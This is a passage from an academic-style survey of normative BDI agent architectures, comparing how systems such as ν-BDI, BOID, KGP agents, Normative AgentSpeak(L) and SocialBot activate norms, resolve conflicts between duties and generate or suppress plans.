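Oren and colleagues use rules, rather than conditions on beliefs, to switch norms on and off. The left side of a rule contains at most one action and any number of norms, and the right side lists norms to add or remove. In their scouting rule, an action on the left brings a norm about clearing the site into force. A rule can also have just a norm on the left, as when an obligation to build a refugee camp creates an obligation to build a road.

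Such rules make tracking harder for an agent that has not yet chosen where to go. Oren and colleagues consider one norm that follows from scouting anywhere, a second that follows only from scouting (5, 6), and a third that follows only from scouting (7, 8). Until the agent picks a site, it must track three possible futures: the first norm alone, the first with the second, and the first with the third. Only actions and other norms can trigger the rules, so unlike ν-BDI's conditions, they cannot directly end a norm when the floodwater goes down by itself.

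Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only when somebody breaks another norm, such as the duty to pay a fine. Oren and colleagues write that their rules can model these duties, but the camp and the road are a poor example because the duty to build the road exists whether or not anyone neglects the camp. A rule for a real breach would have two conditions: a prohibition is in force, and the agent does what it forbids. For example, if a ban on long drives is in force and the agent makes one, the rule could add a duty to report the fuel used.

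ν-BDI could do the same, because the agent stores each violation as a belief and a belief can activate a norm. The ticket fine would take two norms. The first requires a ticket and expires on boarding. A recorded violation of it activates the second, which requires payment of the fine. Meneguzzi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they offer this: they leave it for future work when they describe how violations are stored, but count it among ν-BDI's advantages when they compare it with other systems.

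### What a permission does

Normative AgentSpeak(L) and ν-BDI use only obligations and prohibitions. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave out permissions for simplicity, noting that a permission can be defined as the absence of an obligation to refrain. The earlier n-BDI paper included permissions as exceptions to other norms. In the later n-BDI paper, Criado and colleagues drop them and treat everything as permitted by default.

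Oren and colleagues keep permissions, but only as exceptions. In their example, an agent that clears a site must choose X below 30 and Y equal to 20, but it has permission for X below 40, so clearing (35, 20) is not a violation. Using a permission can still have a downside for the agent. For instance, others may trust it less if it gets permission to build the camp further away than normal.

Their formal definition excuses more than the example suggests, because it covers any non-compliant action that fits the permission's own constraints. This permission doesn't mention Y, so the agent could also clear (35, 50). To prevent that, whoever writes the permission has to repeat that Y equals 20.

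Olson and colleagues also take the order of statements into account. Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions counts as an exception to her ban on sharing her records because she gave it later. If she had given it first, the ban would have cancelled it. A narrow ban, however, limits a broad permission whichever came first. If Karli forbids the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later says that it may share all her records, the agent still won't tell him. This protects her privacy but may not be what she meant.

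Olson and colleagues tested the approach on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, and their agent answered correctly in all of them. The dialogues covered only one kind of action, sharing people's likes and dislikes.

### The words that norms and plans must share

A norm can be correctly recorded and in force but still have no effect on a plan. ν-BDI finds the steps that a norm covers by matching action names, so a ban on `evacuate(X, 2)` applies to the step `evacuate(1, 2)`. If the plan called the same action `relocate`, the agent would find no match and would break the ban. With a norm layer, plan writers no longer have to foresee the norms, but they must use the same names for actions and states as the norm writers.

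Meneguzzi and colleagues describe an option in which an agent compares actions by their effects instead of their names, so `relocate` would count as `evacuate` if it had the same result. The agent and the norm's author would still need common names for the results. Comparing effects can also make permitted actions look forbidden. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that no law forbids being under the influence of opiates. People break the law by using heroin but not by taking prescribed morphine, and an agent that looked only at the effect could not tell these apart.

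Olson and colleagues use an ontology, a large store of concepts and the relations between them. The agent can use it to work out that revealing a prescription is one way of sharing medical records, so a norm and a plan can use different terms. This works only if somebody has entered both concepts and the link between them.

Language models make it easy to write norms, but the norms may not fit the system that has to apply them. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked models for workplace rules that someone could check against the workplace's records. In one example, a model's attendance rule for a restaurant relies on staff testimony, which no record contains. On the main test of 88 goals, the rules produced by simply prompting GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored 83% for fluency, but none passed an automatic check of whether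 they could be applied. Prompting stronger models, including GPT-5.1, also gave a pass rate of zero, though these too are now well behind the best. The check is rough, as it agreed only moderately with human judges.

Kong and colleagues do better by assembling each rule from parts that fit the records and only then turning it into prose. With this method, 51% of the rules passed. But somebody must first supply the vocabulary of roles, actions and records. Adding irrelevant entries to that vocabulary lowered the average quality score by 2.1 points, leaving some entries out lowered it by 5.4, and incorrect entries lowered it by 9.7.

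## How norms become goals and how conflicts are settled

A BDI agent starts plans in response to events, and a recorded norm is not an event, so recording a norm does not make the agent act on it. Several architectures therefore turn norms into events or goals. The resulting duties may conflict with the agent's own goals or with one another, so the agent also needs a way to choose between them.

### An event for each duty

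Dignum and colleagues modified the BDI cycle in 2000 so that the agent adds an event to its queue whenever the condition of an obligation becomes true. They call this a deontic event, and it can trigger plans in the agent's library. The most obvious plan is to achieve *p* whenever the agent has an obligation to achieve *p*. This plan lets an agent take on obligations its designer never heard of, provided the library also has some way to achieve *p*. A commuter agent with a plan for buying tickets would buy one as soon as the ticket rule applied to it, but without that plan it would have a goal it could not pursue.

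The library can also hold plans that respond to the same event by ignoring or evading the duty. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that escapes a burdensome obligation by leaving the country. A commuter agent might get off the train whenever an inspector boards.

This freedom is why Dignum and colleagues reject a simple filter on goals, which would enforce every norm it could. A filter also doesn't help when duties conflict. In their example, members of an academic department are expected to attend the weekly seminar, but one member is obliged to make a phone call at the same time. A filter that enforced both norms would rule out everything that member could do at that time.

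To choose, the agent needs a ranking. Dignum and colleagues distinguish obligations, which an agent owes to a particular other agent and which carry a punishment, from what they call norms. These are standards that benefit the group, such as starting work at nine, and nobody directly punishes a breach. They are called social norms here to avoid confusion. The agent ranks situations by punishment when it reasons about obligations, and by social benefit when it reasons about social norms. Roughly, an agent has an obligation to bring about *p* when *q* holds if two things are true:

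- situations with both *q* and *p* rank above situations with *q* but not *p*;
- in the best situations where *q* holds, *p* holds as well.

For the ticket rule, *q* is riding the train and *p* is having a ticket. Riding with a ticket ranks higher than riding without one because it carries no fine. Social norms have the same definition, with social benefit in place of punishment.

Dignum and colleagues point out that a decent society has a social norm of fulfilling obligations, which gives people a reason to meet them besides fear of punishment. A passenger who expects no inspector therefore still has some reason to pay the fare.

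Each society or organisation has its own ranking, and there may be no objective way to compare an obligation to a colleague with one to a relative. Dignum and colleagues leave such comparisons to the individual agent. A "legalistic" agent puts every obligation above every social norm, and a "social conformist" does the reverse. Dignum and colleagues describe these differences as personality, though in practice the programmer has to choose it.

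### Duties that depend on a decision

Some duties arise only from the agent's decisions. Dignum and colleagues give the example of Al, an agent that gathers information for others. Al owes one task to Bob, its boss, and another to Chris, a co-worker, and cannot do both. Obligations to the boss rank higher, so Al does Bob's task.

Suppose a social norm also requires anyone who does not intend to do a task they owe to tell the person concerned. Al has no duty to tell Bob until it decides against Bob's task. If the task is trivial but failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation, and Al has no way of reaching him, then Al should do the task. An agent that considers only duties already in force would drop the task in one cycle and discover in the next that it must tell Bob and cannot.

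The modified cycle therefore looks ahead:

1. The agent selects events from its queue.
2. It adds potential events, meaning duties that would arise from decisions it might make about those events.
3. It lists the sets of plans that it could adopt together.
4. It chooses one set, using its rankings, and carries on as in the ordinary cycle.

For each task, Al can do it, skip it and tell the person, or skip it silently. That makes nine combinations, but Al cannot do both tasks, so eight remain. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris that it will not do his. If Chris is under severe personal stress, and the organisation has a norm against letting down people in that state, the rankings no longer determine which task to do, and Al may choose either.

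Looking ahead fixes the timing problem, but the number of sets grows quickly. With ten tasks that Al could do together, there would be 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sets, so a practical agent would have to discard most without examining them.

The rankings can also conflict. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a software agent that has committed to buying the same book from three sellers but can spend only $50.

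| Seller | Price | Consequence of not paying | What favours paying this seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $10 cancellation fee | avoiding penalties |
| eBay | $35 | loss of public reputation | the social norm of putting public commitments first |
| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | some hassle | the desire to save money |

El Cheapo is the cheapest even after the fee to Amazon, at $38 compared with $40 for Amazon and $45 for eBay. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg don't name a correct choice, but they suggest that the agent might choose Amazon if its owner doesn't expect to use the other two again, or eBay if the owner uses it regularly and Amazon waives the fee. Their architecture treats desires, obligations and social norms as separate sources of goals. These may contradict one another, but the goals the agent adopts from them must be consistent.

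### BOID: a fixed order of precedence

A cruder solution is to give the sources a fixed ranking. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) ranks the four components that give the architecture its name: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts from its observations and adds conclusions one rule at a time. It can apply a rule if the "if" part is already among its conclusions and the "then" part does not contradict them. When it can apply several rules, it takes one from the highest-ranking component. It then checks all the rules again, starting with beliefs, so that it works out the consequences of each conclusion before drawing the next. When it can apply no more rules, it passes its conclusions to a planner.

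An early conclusion blocks any later one that contradicts it, so the order of the components settles conflicts. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first. The others allow wishful thinking. For example, an agent that puts desires before beliefs may conclude that it is going on a long holiday even though it can't get time off work.

| Order | Type | What can override an earlier intention, apart from beliefs |
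|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social | nothing |
| BOID | social | obligations |
| BODI | social | obligations and desires |
| BIDO | selfish | nothing |
| BDIO | selfish | desires |
| BDOI | selfish | desires and obligations |

A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. A social agent can still break an obligation because of an earlier intention. For example, a BIOD agent, which ranks intentions above obligations, will go to a conference it already plans to attend even if it is obliged to visit its mother-in-law that weekend.

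Broersen and colleagues also use a conference to show how the order matters. An agent has these rules, slightly amended from the original:

- Belief: the flight is expensive, because the secretary has already booked it.
- Belief: if the flight is expensive and the trip stays within budget, the hotel is cheap.
- Belief: if the flight is expensive and the hotel is good, the trip goes over budget.
- Intention: go to the conference.
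- Obligation: if going to the conference, stay within budget.
- Desire: stay in a good hotel.

| Step | BIOD (social) | BIDO (selfish) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | belief: the flight is expensive | belief: the flight is expensive |
| 2 | intention: go to the conference | intention: go to the conference |
| 3 | obligation: stay within budget | desire: stay in a good hotel |
| 4 | belief: the hotel is cheap | belief: the trip goes over budget |
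| 5 | the desire for a good hotel is blocked | the obligation to stay within budget is blocked |

The amendments correct two rules that swap the cheap and good hotels, and add the third belief. BOID can settle only conflicts that the agent's belief rules reveal. Without the third belief, the selfish agent never concludes that it is overspending, so nothing blocks the obligation. It would then send its planner the impossible combination of an expensive flight, a good hotel and a trip within budget. Broersen and colleagues leave the budget out of the selfish agent's result, but their definition of when a rule applies would include it.

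BODI is also a social order, but under it the same rules put the agent in the same hotel as the selfish one. After concluding that the flight is expensive, the agent checks its obligations. The obligation doesn't apply yet, because the agent hasn't concluded that it is going to the conference. The agent then turns to its desire and settles on a good hotel, which puts the trip over budget. When it finally adds the intention to go to the conference, the obligation applies, but too late to have any effect. Al had a similar problem, since a duty that depends on a decision can appear after the agent has already chosen something incompatible with it.

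Broersen and colleagues cite Al's case as a reason to work out complete sets of conclusions before choosing among them. A second version of BOID does this where the ranking leaves ties. It then needs a way to select one set. Broersen and colleagues list six, including picking a set at random and picking the one that overlaps most with the others. They note that all six have drawbacks and leave the question for further research.

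*BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) makes a different criticism, that BOID does not represent the reasons for its priorities between rules. If an agent on its way to meet a friend, as promised, sees a drowning child, BOID gives the right answer as long as a programmer has given the rule about rescuing the child a higher priority than the rule about keeping the promise. The revised architecture adds rules that link an act to its purpose, such as helping the child to save a life or meeting the friend to avoid breaking a promise, so that the agent can compare the purposes. Somebody still has to rank saving lives above keeping promises, but the same ranking would also cover a promise that clashed with rescuing someone from a fire.

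### Priorities in KGP agents

BOID settles conflicts before the agent starts planning, but some conflicts appear only once there is a plan. Sadri, Stathis and Toni handle these in *Normative KGP Agents* by comparing planned actions as well as goals. A normative KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agent keeps its personal goals, reactions to events and social goals separate, each with its own planned actions. The social goals come from obligations.

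Prohibitions go on a separate list of things to avoid. This makes sense because a prohibition usually gives an agent nothing to do. An event or goal can start a plan, but a ban on parking in the city centre should only stop the agent from adopting plans that involve parking there.

In one example, an agent called John has £600. It plans to upgrade its computer by buying a new one for £500, and then receives a £150 parking fine. Upgrading the computer and paying the fine are compatible goals, but the two payments come to £650. One of John's rules is that two actions are incompatible if it can't afford both, and priority rules then determine which action it drops:

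- A socially responsible agent puts social goals first. John pays the fine and can then look for another way to upgrade, such as a new hard disk for £450 or less.
- A selfish agent puts personal goals first, so John buys the computer.
- A socially irresponsible agent has no norms on record, so the fine never becomes a goal.

With £700, the selfish John would buy the computer and pay the fine, while the irresponsible John would still ignore the fine. In another example, John wants to extend its house and plant a large tree. It has duties to inform the local authority about the extension and not to block the neighbour's view. Sadri and colleagues describe informing the authority but planting the tree anyway as a middle ground. By their definitions, a selfish agent would do this, since informing the authority does not interfere with its goals.

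A programmer can attach conditions to the priority rules, which makes them more flexible than BOID's fixed order. John, for example, might put fines first only after a final reminder.

KGP agents deal less well with norms that contradict each other. The agent works out all its obligations and prohibitions together and requires the result to be consistent. If an action is both required and forbidden at the same time, no consistent result exists, so the agent keeps its previous social goals and prohibitions. One contradiction can therefore stop the agent from adopting an unrelated new duty, such as paying the parking fine.

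### When norms conflict with one another

Olson and colleagues sort conflicts between norms by how far the behaviours they cover overlap, a classification they take from Alf Ross's *On Law and Justice* (1958). Two norms conflict if they give incompatible verdicts in circumstances where both apply, for instance if one permits what the other forbids. There are three kinds of conflict, shown here with statements that Karli might make to the agent that looks after her medical records:

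| Kind | Relation between the behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | they are the same | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not share my medical records" |
| Indirect | one is a special case of the other | "You must share my health conditions with my children" and "Do not share my medical records" |
| Intersecting | they overlap, but neither contains the other | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" |

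Another approach is to sort conflicts by the types of norm involved. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a tool by Aires and colleagues that finds potential conflicts in written contracts and labels them as permission-prohibition, permission-obligation or obligation-prohibition. This is useful to a lawyer checking a draft, but an agent also needs to know how the behaviours regulated by two clauses overlap to work out whether one clause is an exception to the other.

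Al's dilemma does not fit either scheme. Al has two obligations to do different things, and they conflict only because it cannot do both. To find a conflict like this, an agent has to look at its plans. Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, have the agent check each new obligation against the norms and intentions it already has, before it adopts the obligation as a desire. There are three possible levels of consistency:

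- strong consistency, if every plan for meeting the obligation is compatible with them;
- weak consistency, if at least one plan is;
- strong inconsistency, if none is.

A weakly consistent obligation is safe only if the agent later picks one of the compatible plans, but the desire it adopts does not record which plans are compatible. The agent checks prohibitions in a similar way and turns a ban on something into a desire for its opposite.

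If the check fails, the agent compares the worst consequences of each course of action. Tufiş and Ganascia's *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (2014) illustrates this with John McCarthy's story *The Robot and the Baby*. A household robot has a built-in prohibition on loving human babies, but a neglectful mother orders it to love her son, who will not eat without affection. The robot breaks the prohibition because it believes that withholding love would have worse consequences. Tufiş and Ganascia programmed this scenario but found it hard to imagine how to evaluate the architecture. Many conflicts between norms don't require comparing consequences, because people often settle them by what they say next.

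### Recency and specificity

Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions, for example, is an exception to her earlier ban. Olson and colleagues' calculus derives such exceptions from the order of her statements and how specific they are.

It begins with a drastic simplification. Statements that the agent must or may do something both count as permissions, and statements that it must not do something count as prohibitions. With the strict default, which forbids whatever Karli has not mentioned, an act is permissible only if a permission in force covers it and no prohibition in force defeats that permission. A prohibition defeats a permission in either of these cases:

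- The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question, but does not cover everything that the permission covers. The order is irrelevant here.

Order matters in the indirect conflict from the table. If Karli says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records, the ban covers everything in the earlier permission, so the agent may no longer tell the children anything. If she gives the ban first, neither case applies. The agent may tell the children about her health conditions but may not share anything else.

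In the intersecting conflict, "Do not upset my husband" rules out only some ways of sharing her records. The agent may therefore share the records except where doing so would upset him, regardless of which statement came first.

Prohibitions therefore take precedence in every partial overlap. This protects private information, but it can cause harm. For example, the agent may not tell a paramedic about Karli's heart condition if doing so would upset her husband. The rule also makes narrow bans hard to lift, because a general permission cannot override them. Karli has to give a later permission that is as narrow as the ban.

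The calculus compares how specific the behaviours are but not how specific the circumstances are, so it gives some odd results. Suppose Karli says "Do not share my medical records while I am in hospital" and later says "You may share my medical records". A person would probably take the hospital ban as an exception that still stands. But both statements concern the same behaviour, so the calculus doesn't treat the ban as narrower, and the later permission overrides it even while she is in hospital.

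With the lenient default, an act is impermissible only if a prohibition in force covers it and no permission defeats that prohibition. A permission defeats a prohibition if it came later and lies entirely within what the prohibition covers. According to Olson and colleagues, conflicts are settled the same way under both defaults, which differ only where Karli has said nothing. For this to be true, their written definition must also require that the permission cover the act in question. Otherwise, permission to tell Karli's husband about her prescriptions would cancel the whole ban, and the agent could tell her employer about her diagnosis.

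Many other methods resolve a conflict by rewriting one of the norms. This one leaves Karli's statements unchanged and works out the answer again each time, so the agent doesn't have to track edits and can always go back to what she said.

### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues built the calculus into SocialBot, a chat agent on Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which food, drink and academic topics they like or dislike, and with whom it may share this. When another user asks about someone's preferences, SocialBot answers only if it can show that the person permits it. Otherwise, it replies that it can't say.

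SocialBot's 1,536 test dialogues were designed to cover all the permutations of conflicts, preferences, norms and questions within this narrow domain. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, then another user asks a question. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say". The two norms intersect where Socrates asks about juice, because the ban covers all drinks but only one listener, while the permission covers any listener but only juice.

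Olson and colleagues compare SocialBot's perfect score with choosing at random among five responses, which is a very low bar. The score is good evidence that the program applies the calculus correctly to simple English sentences, but much weaker evidence that the calculus captures what people mean, because the researchers supplied the expected answers themselves. Plato may well have meant juice as an exception to the ban, in which case SocialBot should have told Socrates about it. The researchers are collecting real conversations, which could show how often users disagree with the agent's reading.

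The test covered only the sharing of preferences, and the calculus handles only one person's norms at a time. If Karli and her husband had a joint medical file, and she permitted the agent to share it but he forbade it, the agent could not weigh her permission against his prohibition.

The calculus's most serious limit for an agent with duties is that an obligation only permits an act and never prompts it. Dignum and colleagues' deontic events could supply that prompt. Their architecture takes the norms as fixed in advance, so it would benefit from a way to interpret changing instructions. A designer combining the two would have to restore the difference between "must" and "may", which the calculus discards. If Karli first says that the agent must tell her children and later says that it may, the designer would also have to decide whether the duty still stands. Olson and colleagues leave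 that kind of conflict for future work.

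## Adding and suppressing plans while the agent runs

A deontic event can start a plan only if the library contains a suitable one. Normative AgentSpeak(L), the system that Meneguzzi and Luck built in 2009, avoids this limit by changing the library. The agent adds a plan to fulfill each obligation it accepts and suppresses the plans that would violate any prohibition it accepts. The ordinary BDI cycle then continues with the changed set of plans.

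### What the agent does to its library

The change depends on whether the norm concerns an action or a state of the world:

| | Action | State |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | add a plan that performs the action | have a planner work out how to reach the state, and add the result as a plan |
| Prohibition | suppress every plan that includes the action | suppress every plan that would bring about the state |

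Suppressing a plan does not stop an agent that has already started it, because the plan has by then become an intention. The agent therefore also has to check its intentions.

When an obligation comes into force, the agent:

1. builds a plan, calling the planner if the obligation concerns a state;
2. adds the plan to the library and starts on it.

When a prohibition comes into force, the agent:

1. scans the library for plans that would violate it;
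2. suppresses them, keeping them in storage;
3. drops any intentions that came from them.

When a norm expires, the agent removes the plan it added to the library for an obligation, or restores the plans it suppressed for a prohibition.

To do this, the agent must be able to read, add and remove its own plans, and drop intentions. AgentSpeak(L) as originally defined has no commands for changing the plan library, although many interpreters, including Jason, provide them. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, the 2009 system extends the language with actions that let an agent scan and modify its library.

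### When the change takes effect

A norm can reach the agent before it comes into force, while it is in force or after it has expired. The agent therefore checks both conditions when it accepts the norm:

| Activation condition | Expiration condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | installs a plan that waits for the activation condition |
| true | false | changes the library at once, and installs a plan that waits for the expiration condition |
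| false | true | nothing |
| true | true | nothing |

Suppose a commuter agent learns at breakfast that passengers must buy a ticket. The norm comes into force when the agent reaches the station and expires when it boards the train. Neither condition holds yet, so the agent installs a waiting plan. In simplified notation, it could look like this:

`+at(station) : not on(train) <- activate(ticketNorm).`

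Here `activate` stands for the procedure above for an obligation that comes into force. The plan does nothing while the agent is at home. When the agent arrives at the station, its new belief creates an event that triggers the plan. The agent then adds a plan for buying a ticket, starts on it, and installs a second waiting plan:

`+on(train) : true <- expire(ticketNorm).`

When the agent boards, this plan removes the ticket-buying plan from the library. The waiting plans and their triggers are ordinary, so the BDI cycle tracks the norm without a separate monitor.

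However, nothing makes the commuting plan wait for the ticket. The agent now has two intentions, one to board the train and one to buy a ticket, and it performs one step of one intention per turn. If it alternates between them, it may board before it has paid. Comparing architectures, Winikoff and colleagues class this one as unable to add steps to comply with a norm, because it adds a separate goal and leaves the original plan unchanged.

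Meneguzzi and Luck implemented the method in AgentSpeak(L) and released the code as open source. They showed that an agent can change its plan library in response to norms that arrive while it is running. They did not measure how long the scans take with a large library, or how often agents still reach their goals after prohibitions have removed some of their plans.

### How the planner makes a plan

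The planner comes from AgentSpeak(PL), an extension of AgentSpeak(L) by the same two researchers. *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)* (Meneguzzi and Luck, 2009) describes how the planner builds new plans out of old ones. It treats each existing low-level plan as a single operation, with the plan's context condition as the precondition and the beliefs the plan adds or deletes as the effects. It then searches for a sequence of operations that leads from the agent's current beliefs to the desired state. The agent turns this sequence into a new plan in which each step calls one of the old plans.

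The new plan also needs a context condition, so that the agent can reuse it safely. Meneguzzi and Luck describe an agent with a car and a motorcycle, both with enough fuel, that makes a plan to drive the car to work. If the context condition listed everything the agent believed at the time, the agent couldn't use the plan when the motorcycle's tank was empty. If the condition left out the car's fuel, the agent might run out on the way.

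Their solution is to include the preconditions of every step, except those that an earlier step makes true. They illustrate this with a factory cell in which an agent moves parts between processing units. To move a part, the agent needs the part to be on the first unit and the second unit to be empty. One generated plan has three steps:

1. Move part 1 from unit 1 to unit 2.
2. Process it there.
3. Move it from unit 2 to unit 3.

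The context condition requires part 1 to be on unit 1 and units 2 and 3 to be empty. It does not require part 1 to be on unit 2, because the plan's first step puts it there. When the condition holds, the plan succeeds as long as nothing outside the plan interferes.

Meneguzzi and Luck tested plan reuse by sending between 10 and 100 parts, of three types, through a simulated cell. One agent had 12 handwritten plans that covered every situation in the test. Two others started with 7 plans and a planner. The one that planned from scratch for every part was much slower throughout. The one that stored its plans did most of its planning at the start, and its running time approached that of the agent with handwritten plans as the number of parts grew. It eventually became faster than that agent because its stored plans were sequences without branches.

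This result depends on the same few problems recurring. If an agent's obligations keep changing, it will have to plan from scratch much more often. Meneguzzi and Luck also warn that new plans may interact badly with old ones, and too many plans with the same trigger may slow the agent's responses.

New plans also make prohibitions harder to apply. Suppose a rule now forbids processing parts in unit 2. The agent's three-step plan contains no forbidden action itself, since it only calls other plans. If the agent suppresses just the low-level processing plan, it can still start the three-step plan. It will then move part 1 to unit 2 and get stuck, with the part blocking the unit. To avoid this, the scan has to follow each plan's sub-goals down to the actions.

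Prohibitions on states raise a similar problem. The planner works out a plan's effects from the beliefs that the plan adds and deletes. If a plan causes the forbidden state through an action in the outside world, but its author didn't write that effect into the plan as a belief, a scan based on those beliefs will miss it.

### Conditions that become false again

The method assumes that once an activation or expiration condition becomes true, it stays true. This is reasonable for dates, since a tax deadline that has passed stays passed, but wrong for many everyday conditions. For example, the commuter agent leaves the train every evening and returns to the station the next morning, but by then its ticket norm has expired.

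A norm can also have no effect if it arrives at the wrong moment. Suppose the agent receives the flood-response ban on evacuating people into an unsafe area, applied to area 4, while area 4 is safe. The activation condition is false and the expiration condition is true, so the agent does nothing. If area 4 floods an hour later, the agent can still send people there.

ν-BDI avoids this by creating a new instance of the norm whenever the activation condition holds again. The 2009 system could do something similar by keeping every accepted norm and installing a new waiting plan each time the norm expires. It would also need to treat a norm that arrives after its expiration condition has come true as dormant, and not as finished.

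### What suppression takes away

The flood-response plan has ten bindings when there are five areas to choose from outside the high-risk category. If these are areas 2 to 6, a ban on evacuating into area 2 rules out four bindings and leaves six lawful ones. Suppressing the plan removes all ten, so the agent can no longer use it to evacuate anyone, even to a safe area.

Norms in the 2009 system can refer either to very specific instances of a plan or to all its instances. Whoever writes the ban would have to list the four forbidden instances, and more for every other area that might flood, or lose the whole plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues later called this a serious obstacle to wide adoption. They describe removing whole plans as a "rather coarse blanket retraction", and their ν-BDI restricts a plan's bindings instead.

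The agent stores suppressed plans and restores them when the ban expires, so it doesn't gradually lose its abilities as norms come and go. But it still can't use those plans during the ban, which may outlast a flood.

Restoring plans is also less simple than it sounds:

- If two bans cover the same plan, the agent must not restore it when only the first expires, so it has to record which norms are responsible for each suppression.
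- Jason inserts a new plan at either the beginning or the end of the library, and the interpreter consults earlier plans first. A restored plan may therefore come back with a different priority. A commuter that used to drive by default might start taking the train after a temporary driving ban, simply because its driving plan is now last.
- Restoring a plan doesn't restart the intentions that the agent dropped.

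Dropping an intention partway through can be dangerous. Suppose the agent is evacuating area 1 to area 2. Its first step is to isolate area 1, which makes area 2 unsafe and brings the ban into force. The agent then drops the intention and suppresses the plan, leaving people trapped in area 1. Even when the agent restores the plan, nothing triggers it, because the news of the flood that first triggered it has passed. A designer would need to add a recovery plan for each intention that is unsafe to abandon halfway, which again requires foresight.

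### After the agent accepts a norm

The 2009 method begins once the agent has accepted a norm. Other components decide whether to accept or ignore the norm and check that it is consistent with those the agent already has.

Without such a check, the result can depend on the order in which norms arrive. Suppose one norm requires the agent to deploy emergency services and another forbids it. If the obligation comes first, the agent adds a deployment plan, then suppresses it when the ban arrives. If the ban comes first, the agent suppresses its existing deployment plans, then adds a new one for the obligation. Unless it checks new plans against earlier bans, it will deploy the services despite the ban. Tufiş and Ganascia's consistency test could provide this check.

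The agent also decides too early whether to accept a norm, before it can take account of circumstances. An agent might sensibly accept a ban on deleting files and later find a virus in one of them. By then it has suppressed its plans for deleting files, so its selection function cannot compare the harm of the virus with the harm of breaking the rule. Winikoff and colleagues make the same criticism, that the agent cannot decide to violate a norm. It could still fail to meet an obligation by accident, for instance if the ticket machine is broken.

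This makes the method better suited to norms that an agent should follow without exception. Removing the plans that violate such a norm means the agent doesn't need to reconsider the norm every time it selects a plan.

### Generating plans before the agent runs

Other researchers have also automated plan writing, without norms in mind. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that fills an AgentSpeak library before the agent starts. ATL describes what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what everyone else does. For example, a formula can mean that agents A and B have a strategy that eventually makes *p* true. The user supplies a model of the environment and a goal in this form. An existing program, MCMAS, then looks for a strategy that achieves the goal, and ATLantis turns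 any strategy it finds into plans.

Léveillé demonstrates the tool on a small game. Two agents try to collect a treasure on a grid with four rows, three columns and some obstacles. Both must mine the treasure while standing on its square, and each can mine only once. At first, neither agent knows its own exact position or the other's.

ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for one of the two agents, one for each possible state of its knowledge. The agent may have narrowed a row down to any non-empty set of the four rows, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 possibilities, and a column down to any non-empty set of the three columns, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 7. There are two agents to locate, so the total is (15 × 7)<sup>2</sup> = 11,025. The plans' context conditions never overlap, so exactly one plan fits each state of knowledge.

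The tool took just under five minutes, far quicker than writing the plans by hand. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Léveillé tested only this game. The tool also assumes that actions have predictable results and that all the other agents know everything about the environment. MCMAS returns any strategy that works, so the plans can be inefficient. In the demonstration, one agent spent a turn trying to move off the edge of the grid.

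ATLantis does not handle norms. A user could write a prohibition into the goal, such as that the agents keep away from a certain square until they reach the treasure, but it would then be an absolute constraint that the user has to know in advance. To let the agent respond to norms as they change, the user could instead add a variable for each norm, recording whether the agent believes the norm is in force, believes it is not, or is unsure. Each variable would triple the number of plans, so with 20 norms the game would need 11,025 × 3<sup>20</sup> plans, or about 38 trillion.

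Combining ATLantis with the 2009 method would also make the agent drop intentions to fulfil obligations, such as buying a ticket. This is because each generated plan begins by dropping all the agent's current intentions, as its knowledge has changed. ATLantis saves the designer a great deal of writing, but the designer still has to foresee what the agent will face. Léveillé notes that ATLantis can't generate plans for environments where new variables and actions keep appearing.

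### Generating plans on demand

A language model can write plans while the agent is running, without a formal model of each action's effects. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues have the agent request new plans whenever it has no applicable plan for an event. The model receives descriptions of the agent's goals, beliefs and actions, and may invent new goals and beliefs but not new actions. The only test task was finding the way home on a grid, which four models from early 2025 attempted five times each. The best succeeded every time and the worst only once, though much stronger models are now available.

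This system doesn't handle norms either, and it could undo the effect of suppressing plans. If a prohibition removes the only applicable plan for a goal, the agent can't handle the event, so it requests a new plan. The language model isn't given the prohibition and still has the forbidden action on its list, so it may well write the same plan again. This is less likely in AgentSpeak(PL) because its planner builds new plans only from those in the library, which no longer contains the suppressed plan. With a language model, the agent would have to remove the forbidden action from the list or check every new plan before adding it.

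## Predicting which norms a plan would break

An agent doesn't have to suppress a whole plan if it can work out which bindings of the plan would break a norm. Sometimes it only needs to check the plan's steps. For example, if a ban on evacuating people into area 2 is already in force, the agent can reject every binding that includes `evacuate(1, 2)`. But a plan can also bring a norm into force partway through, or cause a forbidden state without including any forbidden action. To predict these violations, the agent needs to know the effects of its actions.

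Ordinary BDI programs don't specify what effects an action should have. As Meneguzzi and colleagues explain, the agent sends an action to its environment and then perceives whatever happens. The agent has only the action's name, though the programmer presumably knows what to expect.

### Comparing effects with norms

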